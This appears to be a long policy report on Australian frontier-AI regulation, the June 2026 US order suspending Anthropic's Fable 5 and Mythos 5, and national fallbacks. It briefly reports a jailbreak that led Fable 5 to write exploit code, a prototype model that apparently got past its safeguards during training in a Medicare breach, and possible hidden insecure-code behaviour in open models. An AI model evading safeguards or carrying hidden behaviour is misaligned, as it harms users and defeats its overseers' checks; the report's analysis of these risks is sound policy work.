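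The review recommends exploring secondments and staff exchanges with frontier developers. Australia is short of people who understand these models, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find qualified testers. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to offend it. The regulator could reduce that risk by barring staff from cases involving a company they have recently worked for and requiring a waiting period before they join a developer.

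The AI Safety Institute is in a more awkward position because it is Anthropic's research partner under the MOU but would assess the company's models under the planned law. It also belongs to the industry department. That department signed the MOU, and its ministers' brief put encouraging Anthropic's investment first. An independent budget and a legal right to publish its findings would help protect the institute's judgement.

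### Europe, South Korea and the size of the market

The European Union and South Korea already have laws covering general-purpose models. The table compares these laws with Australia's plans. The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough measure of its size and cost.

| | European Union | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 450 million | About 52 million | About 27 million |
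| Law | AI Act | AI Basic Act | Planned AI standards |
| Status | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026, with at least a year before any fines | Bill due in early 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, with the threshold not settled |
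| Main safety duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Identify and reduce risks, run a system for monitoring and handling incidents | Security controls, independent assessment, incident reports |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | Not set |

The EU can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The law gave companies a reason to accept a voluntary code of practice, because following the code is a convenient way to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia could combine law and agreement in the same way, by putting the duty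 in statute and the technical details in a code that developers help write.

Australia's plan goes further than the EU's rules in one respect, because its security requirement would cover every stage of a model's development. The EU's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Straits Times describes the model in the Medicare breach as a prototype that got past its safeguards during training, so the EU's reporting duty probably would not have applied. Australia's reporting duty would also need to cover every stage of development to apply in such a case.

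South Korea's maximum fine is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or Google. A foreign developer with large sales or many users in the country must also appoint a local representative, so the government at least has a contact there. The developers probably cooperate with Seoul more because they want Korean customers and memory chips than because they fear the fine.

#### What a small market can demand

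A developer will stay in a market as long as it earns more there than the rules cost. Suppose it makes a yearly profit of A$5 per resident (an invented figure). The EU is then worth A$2.25 billion a year, South Korea A$260 million and Australia A$135 million. The developer would stay in all three if each law cost A$50 million a year to follow, but would leave only Australia if each cost A$200 million.

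Developers can withhold products even from a large market. In 2024 Meta kept new AI models that handle both images and text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Australia wants new models on the same day American users get them, so a delay could be as unwelcome as a withdrawal.

The easiest way for Australia to keep developers is to ask for work they already do. Anthropic and OpenAI must report serious incidents in Europe, and a 2025 California law sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Requiring a similar report to Canberra would add much less to their compliance costs than requiring a special Australian test before each release.

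Fines are also hard to collect, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Australia can count only on a company's money, contracts and property within its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have Australian customers and data centre arrangements, so both are easier to punish than a developer that only sells over the internet.

This gives some support to the argument by Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain. She wants the country to attract computing power for training. The review also recommends encouraging developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage". Arabia's "only" is too strong, because the EU enforces its rules mainly through its market. But a small country may need local investment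 to make up for having few customers. That investment also gives the country more to lose if a developer threatens to move it elsewhere, so the rules should be in place before the country depends on it.

### Taking the standards abroad

A duty imposed by several countries is harder for a developer to avoid than one imposed by Australia alone. Albanese sought support at the United Nations in September 2026, where Australia joined more than 20 other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa, in a statement that AI must remain under human direction and control. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reports that Albanese denied the speech had set back the effort and said he would wait for the outcome of Trump's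 meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping.

Trump objected to international control, whereas Australia is planning a national law. But Washington may object to national rules too. It has called Australia's planned social media rules censorship and said they would treat American companies unfairly, and it could raise similar objections to the AI standards while the technology deal is still unfinished.

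In November Albanese promoted the standards to the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Manila. He announced a digital cooperation package to develop AI safety standards, reduce regulatory and technical barriers, and train workers. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) notes that he gave little detail about how to fund the package or carry it out.

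ASEAN has nearly 700 million people, so a common reporting duty would matter to any developer that hopes to sell there. But its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, and its members regulate AI differently. Singapore already has agreements with the developers and experience testing models, so it has little need to follow Australia's lead. Australia also had no finished law to show the others. Members could agree more easily on a short common reporting form than on the full standards, and developers would find it harder to argue that the cost of complying justified keeping a model out of the region.

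Australia remained close to the United States on other parts of AI policy. Around the time of the ASEAN summit, it joined Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom and others in a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Australia can work with the United States on supply chains while disagreeing with it about safety rules, and it will have to if it wants both American models and a law that binds the companies that make them.

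## How access can be withdrawn, and by whom

In June 2026, Australians lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models three days after Anthropic released them. The US government had ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone. The government was worried about a security flaw and had no dispute with Australia. Australian users can also lose access through a decision by the developer or a cloud provider, usually with less publicity.

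### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

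On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. in Washington officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., noon on Saturday in Sydney.

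Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

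Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

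The tests were Anthropic's own, but if they are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker little that a Chinese model could not already supply.

#### The doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. The department had told companies in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export unless someone transferred the technology or the source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review interprets a 2016 rule in much the same way.

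An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

None of this helped Australians at the time, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, sooner than a court would normally settle such a question.

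### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

To obey the order and keep American customers connected, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. Providers of online AI services know roughly where a user is, and a user can hide even that with a virtual private network, as Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot of the Queensland University of Technology point out. Location was also the wrong test, because the order shut out an Australian working in California but allowed an American in Melbourne.

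Business customers were even harder to check. Many connect Claude to their own software, so their requests reach Anthropic through a company's account and may come from an automated agent. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company could break the rules if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to Fable 5. Anthropic had no time to check thousands of such arrangements, so it disabled both models.

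If developers start verifying nationality, a future order could be more selective, cutting off Australians but not Americans. That would be worse for Australia, because American customers would have much less reason to protest.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, allowing Anthropic to supply it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes these as more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so an Australian engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at an Australian one. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

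He removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small number of selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
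| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also made several promises to the US government:

- early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the government's testers;
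- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power for government testing and research;
- joint research by dedicated teams.

Some of this continued earlier work, since American officials had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years.

### What Australians lost, and whether the MOU helped

The direct loss was small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few Australian organisations are likely to have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model faced the greatest risk of disruption. Hyland-Wood and her co-authors write that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access without warning or a backup plan. That is fair as a description of Fable 5, but organisations could go back to the model they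 had used a week earlier.

For the first fortnight, Australians had capability parity with Americans only because no American customer had the models either. A gap opened on 26 June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

Australia's MOU with Anthropic made no visible difference. Lutnick's order had no exception for countries that had signed agreements with the company. British users lost Fable 5 at the same time, although the UK had more agreements than Australia and had helped test the model.

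The stronger access clause sketched earlier, with two days' notice and six months of continued access to the previous model, would also have changed little, because Anthropic announced the shutdown publicly that day and kept its older models running. Australia lacked a way to get its own banks, hospitals and power companies onto Lutnick's list, and only the US government could offer one.

The promises made to the US government are close to what Australian officials want from developers. Washington got them in less than three weeks because it could keep Anthropic's best product off the market.

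### Project Glasswing and staged access

Even without an order, a developer may choose staged access, releasing a model to selected users first and to others later or never. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's cyber skills. Members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme, could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

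*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. The five it names, Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, are all American. Only a few foreign governments, including the UK's, could evaluate the model at first, and European Union institutions openly demanded access, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

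Starting with the large American firms made sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, Australian hospitals get the fix too. But Microsoft won't look for flaws in software that only Australian agencies use, so someone in Australia needs access to the model to find them.

Australian organisations gained access in June 2026, about two months after the first American firms. No separate Australian terms appear to be public. Under the programme's general terms, Anthropic chooses the members, who use the model for defence. They use it through a service that Anthropic runs, so they would lose access if the company ended the service.

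The delay may not have done much harm. The earlier estimates put openly available models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so attackers could expect a model like Mythos Preview between August and November. Australian defenders who were given access in June still had a head start of two to five months, but a country that waited until the end of the year would probably have had none.

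The order almost immediately prevented foreign members of Glasswing from moving up to Mythos 5. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, the company was still coordinating with the US government over when its international partners could have the newer model. The government therefore had a say in Glasswing's membership even without a licence requirement.

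On 26 June OpenAI also limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the US government. It did so at the administration's request and promised wider access within weeks. There was no formal order for anyone to challenge in court. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Australia therefore has to persuade both the developer and the US government to include it in the first stage of a release, and its MOU is only with the developer.

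### Other points of failure

#### Price and conditions of use

When Fable 5 came back, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After 7 July they had to buy usage credits to keep using it. A university department with a fixed budget might have had to stop, even though nobody had banned the model.

The conditions of use changed too. The new filter blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks. A government agency whose privacy rules forbid such retention can't use the model.

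#### A shortage of computing power

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying US$200 a month, and cheaper plans had to wait about a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of the chips needed to serve everyone. In a worse shortage, a developer could ration by country instead of by price, serving its largest markets first, as Merchant fears. An Australian customer would have trouble proving that this had happened, because slow service looks much the same whatever the cause.

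#### An American cloud in Australia

An American model hosted in a Sydney data centre is still subject to American law, even though the data centre keeps information in Australia. Lutnick's order covered "in-country" transfers, meaning those between parties within a foreign country. If the US government applied the same rule to a model on an Amazon server in Sydney, Amazon would need a licence to let Australians use it. In July, customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also waited longer for its return than those who bought it from Anthropic.

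The risk extends beyond AI. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The Australian Government's AI platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so Defence's warning about offshore systems also applies to some onshore ones.

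#### A developer's quarrel with its own government

Anthropic's contract talks with the US Department of Defense broke down because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began looking for other suppliers.

The designation did not stop Australians from using Claude, but an Australian defence company that sells to the Pentagon may have to keep Claude out of that work. It might then drop Claude in Australia too, so that it could use one supplier for everything. Australia had signed its first MOU with a developer that was already in serious trouble with the US government, and the MOU has no clause covering what happens if that trouble gets worse.

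### Does weaponised interdependence describe the June order?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can turn an ordinary economic network into a source of power. Networks often grow around a few hubs because this is efficient. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

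SWIFT is a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Frontier AI has the same structure because a few American companies serve most of the world. Lutnick closed a hub with one letter, although his legal authority to do so was in doubt.

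The purpose he describes, coercion, fits this case less well, because a government that uses a chokepoint to coerce normally wants something from the people it cuts off. Washington wanted nothing from Australia or France in return for Fable 5. It made demands of Anthropic, the company that runs the hub, and restored access once Anthropic had met enough of them.

Only two weeks after the order, the administration also put pressure on OpenAI's release, which suggests a wider worry about models with strong cyber skills rather than an attempt to punish Anthropic over its feud with the Pentagon. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which Washington would weaponise AI against traditional allies, but the evidence about motive does not support so strong a claim.

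Renda's argument that allies counted for little is stronger. If officials feared China and Russia, they could have limited the rule to those countries, and Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries from using its models. Officials may have feared that a hostile user would connect through an allied country. Even so, Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using those legal grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The first exemption also went only to American organisations.

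Indifference seems a more accurate word than coercion, and it is in some ways harder to plan for. A coerced country can give in or bargain, but in June Australia could only wait, because no concession it could make would have brought Fable 5 back.

The panopticon effect may last longer than the ban did. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials about patterns of misuse and to show them its threat reports before publishing them. It also keeps customer data for 30 days, including what Australian users have asked Fable 5, and American courts can order an American company to hand over records. There is no sign that US officials have asked for this data. Before giving the model sensitive material, an Australian agency should still consider that they could.

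Farrell and Newman expect countries to look for ways around a hub once they see a state use it against others. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, France announced a further €655 million for national AI within about a week of the order and referred explicitly to the shutdown.

### The "trusted partners" talks

The leaders of the G7, which does not include Australia, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was still in force. At the opening dinner, several delegates raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban so they could access American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

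The delegates had not settled who the partners would be. A diplomatic source quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said they could be countries or companies. The difference is large for Australia. As a trusted country, it could decide for itself which hospitals and banks needed a model most. If Washington instead approved companies one by one, Australia's large banks would probably get access, but a regional water utility might never apply.

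French President Emmanuel Macron pushed for European access and discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). At a lunch with the leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but that the lunch produced nothing binding.

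In their joint statement of 17 June, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The access scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left.

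Nine days later Lutnick wrote of "trusted partners" in his letter to Anthropic, but he meant the American organisations in its annex. The allies' request for an exemption became less urgent after he lifted the controls, and there is no public sign that the talks produced a permanent scheme. A scheme agreed in July would have been useful for the next restricted model.

Washington created its own process in early August, when the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) notes that the models it covers and the thresholds it uses are also secret. An Australian official can't tell from public information whether a new model will face a review, or whether allies have any standing in one.

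### What the White House accord provides

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Super intelligence is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that developers of frontier models should set up:

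1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

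The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the industry regulating itself. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The reported terms contain nothing on access for allies. They do not guarantee foreign customers equal treatment or notice of a suspension, and they do not limit the government's power to send another letter like the one of 12 June. They also do not specify what the Australian government should be told when an American model breaks into an Australian website.

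Allies could benefit indirectly if better controls prevent incidents, because officials would have fewer reasons to issue emergency orders. Foreign governments could also ask to see the outside auditors' findings, but they would need the company's agreement because the auditors report to the companies' boards.

In the Lowy Institute's *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, Vikas Kumar reads the accord as evidence that the institutions around AI now change almost as fast as the technology. He advises Australia to stay connected enough to frontier AI development to respond as it changes. The American rules for access changed four times between June and September, through three letters from Lutnick and the unpublished August framework. Australia's MOU with Anthropic has no procedure for revising its terms when the American rules change.

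## Preparing for the loss of a partner

An agreement may give Australia early notice of a cut-off, but agencies and businesses still need an alternative while a model is unavailable. In June 2026 they could still use Anthropic's older models, because the suspension covered only the two newest. A broader order could leave them with only the alternatives they had set up beforehand.

The table compares six fallbacks. Costs and times are rough estimates where nobody has published a figure.

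| Fallback | Cost | Time needed | Capability kept in a cut-off | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A contract and tests for each | Weeks to months | Frontier, if only one company fails | The US government, if all are American |
| Open-weight model run locally | About US$500,000 a server, plus staff | Weeks, or months if chips are scarce | About four months behind the frontier | New versions, replacement chips |
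| Closed weights in a secure facility | A share of a A$2 billion platform | About three years for the platform | The version already installed | Updates, the platform's operator, US law |
| Reserved local capacity | Rent, or a fee for a right of recall | Months in an existing data centre | None without a model to run | The operator, and US law if it is American |
| National model | Tens of millions of dollars for a small one; A$4.5–5 billion for public "AI factories" | Months for a small one; five years for the factories | Below the frontier | Chips |
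| Joint frontier model | US$1 billion for one training run; about US$500 billion for a full effort | 2028 or later | Near the frontier, if it succeeds | Chips, the other members |

### A second supplier

A second supplier is usually the cheapest fallback. To use one, an agency needs another contract, software that can switch between models, and tests showing that the second model can do the agency's work.

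How much a second supplier helps an agency depends on the cause of the cut-off. Suppose each of two American developers has a 5% chance a year of failing its customers for its own reasons, and there is a 2% chance a year that the US government restricts both (all figures are invented). An agency with one supplier faces a risk of about 7% a year of losing access. A second supplier lowers the risk of losing all access to just over 2%, and a third American developer would hardly lower it further.

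Something like the second case happened in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request while Fable 5 was still unavailable. A supplier outside the United States, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, would reduce the remaining risk, but its model would be weaker.

### Open-weight models, including Chinese ones

The weights are free to download, so the main costs are machines and staff to run them. A server with eight 288-gigabyte chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, just enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model that takes up two terabytes.

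According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with unrestricted open weights on 16 June, four days after the US order. An Australian agency with a spare server could have installed it while Fable 5 was switched off.

A Chinese open model running on an isolated machine in Canberra sends nothing to China, and Beijing can't turn it off. But testers can't rule out hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in particular circumstances, and its answers on some political subjects may be slanted. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours using Chinese or American open models wherever a country can adapt them securely and cheaply. It also predicts that regulators and insurers will reject Chinese controllers in critical infrastructure, however cheap they are. An agency could reasonably use a Chinese model for drafts that staff will read, and keep it away from software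 and control systems. Mistral's open models are an alternative for more sensitive work.

Merchant objects that developers may stop releasing the weights of their best models as competition between the great powers grows. Australia would then miss the next version, but the copy it already had would keep working. The objection therefore matters a great deal if access is cut off for years, but very little if it is cut off for three weeks.

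### Closed weights in a secure facility

A developer can also install a closed model on classified Australian machines. Users would then still have a frontier model on the first day of a cut-off, which they could not get from an open model. The A$2 billion Top Secret platform is the obvious place to install it, although that sum pays for a whole secure cloud, not just AI.

Merchant points out that each new version needs fresh permission and another transfer. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* similarly argues that Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model and find within six months that the developer had moved on to its successor. The article compares this with the F-35 fighter, which needs continual reprogramming. Australia and the UK set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the aircraft's mission data.

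An F-35 that misses one update can still fly, and an installed model would still run during a short cut-off. The greater worry is legal, because the June order covered transfers within a foreign country. Australia should therefore ask for a licence that expressly allows it to keep using an installed version if Washington blocks later ones.

The Lowy Institute also asks who would control a model that had learned from years of intelligence marked "Australian Eyes Only". The marking protects the documents, but no rule yet determines who may use the abilities a model gains from them. Australia needs to agree on this with the developer before giving the model any of the documents.

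### Reserved capacity in local data centres

The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) proposes that foreign companies set aside a guaranteed share of their Australian data centres for local use, beyond the reach of a foreign government or head office. The article compares this with the country's strategic fuel reserve. Unlike fuel, however, the reserved chips would be useful only with a model to run on them, so this option has to be combined with one of the others.

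An operator could rent the reserved machines to other customers who agree to give them up within hours if the government needs them. If 2,500 chips rented for US$3 an hour each (an invented price), keeping them idle would cost about US$66 million a year, while a right of recall priced at a tenth of the rent would cost US$6.6 million. The government would have to exercise this right occasionally to check that it works.

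Merchant doubts that Australian-owned computing power would solve the problem, because it replaces dependence on an American cloud provider with dependence on American chips. She is probably right over ten years, but the two kinds of dependence are very different over three weeks, since a cloud provider can stop a service the same day, while installed chips keep running after exports stop. She also argues that Australia can't afford to run all its inference this way, partly because its pension funds have to seek high returns. That is a good reason to limit Australian-owned capacity to essential work.

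### A national model below the frontier

People who argue about the cost of a national model often use figures that measure different things:

- Tens of millions of dollars would train a good model with 30 billion parameters in about three months, including data, staff and testing.
- More than US$1 billion is the forecast cost of training a single frontier model by 2027, according to USSC, the Sydney centre that published Merchant's report.
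- A$4.5–5 billion over five years would pay for government-owned "AI factories" to develop Australian AI.
- About US$500 billion is one estimate of the whole cost of developing AI at the frontier.

A$5 billion is about US$3.5 billion at the exchange rate in Treasury's April brief. That might pay for three frontier training runs, with almost nothing left for failed experiments, data centres or the next model. USSC notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

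A national model can still be useful below that level. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025, on condition that everything run on French-controlled infrastructure and the data stay under French jurisdiction.

#### Mistral, Cohere and Matilda

Mistral's business is growing quickly. The company announced a €3 billion funding round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round, which values Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral operates in 20 countries and plans to spend part of the money on computing power for training. But Brookings points to its growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. A French model would remain available after an order like the one in June, but a halt to chip exports would slow the development of its successor.

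On 29 October Cohere (2026) announced the first close of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the Canadian government is putting in up to C$1.6 billion and that the company has promised to stay Canadian. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) adds that Cohere will invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. The company has 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier.

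In April Cohere also announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls it effectively an acquisition, because Cohere's shareholders were to own about 90% of the combined company.

Investors evidently believe in both companies, which makes the companies more dependable as second suppliers but does not show that they are catching up with the frontier. Cohere's full round would total about US$5 billion, while Brookings expects five American companies to make more than US$700 billion in capital investments in 2026.

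Australia's Matilda is much smaller. The Melbourne start-up Maincode opened its chat model and coding agent to the public in July (Dougherty and Croft, 2026, *Melbourne start-up Maincode announces widespread access to Matilda AI coding agent*). Matilda runs on hardware in Melbourne and is still in beta. The company recommends it for everyday work such as drafting and summarising, and admits it is sometimes too cautious or misses context.

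Maincode has stopped calling its work "sovereign" because it relies on foreign partners for hardware, connectivity and software. Information Age's *Maincode debuts Matilda AI after ditching sovereign label* quotes Maincode's chief executive, Dave Lemphers, saying that the company did not train Matilda only on Australian data.

Other Australian models also need scrutiny. Dougherty and Croft mention Ginan, which another local company built on Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model. In November Trellis Data launched Agentaus 1, which has 220 billion parameters. The company said the model ranked 43rd in the world but did not identify the ranking, according to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*. An agency should test any of these models on its own work before relying on it.

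### A model built by several countries

A group of countries could share the cost of training a frontier model, which none of them can bear alone. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training with writing a book and inference with printing copies. The members would pay for training together, and each would run the model at home. A great advantage of this fallback is that once every member holds the weights, none can switch off another's service.

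The article counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has worked in California for years, so far fewer would be easy to recruit. The article also describes a project between the University of Bristol and France's computing agency on training shared models without moving each country's data, which would remove a common objection to cooperation.

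Whether the partners can afford the plan depends heavily on the cost estimate. Ten partners splitting the cost equally would each pay US$100 million for a US$1 billion training run, but US$50 billion for a US$500 billion effort. A coalition that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to train a new model at least once a year, so the estimate of US$100 million each is much too low.

#### Smaller aims

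Brookings doubts that another general-purpose model is worth the money when near-frontier Chinese models are almost free. It suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and ports, where buyers care who controls the system. Even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could plausibly provide tens of billions.

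The proposed answer is for governments to commit part of their existing procurement spending to the coalition's products. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. Committing 1% of that would create €20 billion of demand a year, and suppliers could borrow against the contracts.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), written for Cambridge's Bennett School, calls complete self-reliance an illusion and favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. One example is the supply chain for light-based components in AI chips, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms each make a different part. Such ties may make a cut-off less likely, because every member has something to lose, but if one happened, they would not give an Australian agency a model to use.

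Middle powers can evidently restrict supplies to each other as well. Liu also notes that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then developed its own.

#### Cost, control and speed

The EU has already found it hard to share the cost. In February 2025 it hoped to put €20 billion into very large AI data centres called gigafactories. The tender it opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from Brussels.

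Sharing control is just as difficult, because every member wants the site, the jobs and a leading role for its own company. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and firm orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. It recommends that an AI coalition give members access in proportion to their contributions and decide large questions by supermajority, so that one country can't block a decision.

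Washington would have some control too. Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings considers a good starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and nobody has confirmed that Washington sent the letter. But the wording is broad enough to worry Australia, which has signed the Pax Silica declaration.

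Speed may be the hardest of the three. The OECD.AI article forecast five gigafactories by 2027, while Brookings expects the first around mid-2028. Noetra's target date for a model that combines text, images and other data is around the 2028 financial year. A coalition formed now would have to aim for the frontier of 2028 or later, and it could not help if a partner cut off access in 2027.

### Negotiating access or building a substitute

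Merchant prefers that Australia negotiate rather than build its own model. She argues that if Washington restricts frontier models, an Australian one would be too far behind to replace them, and if it doesn't, importing would be cheaper.

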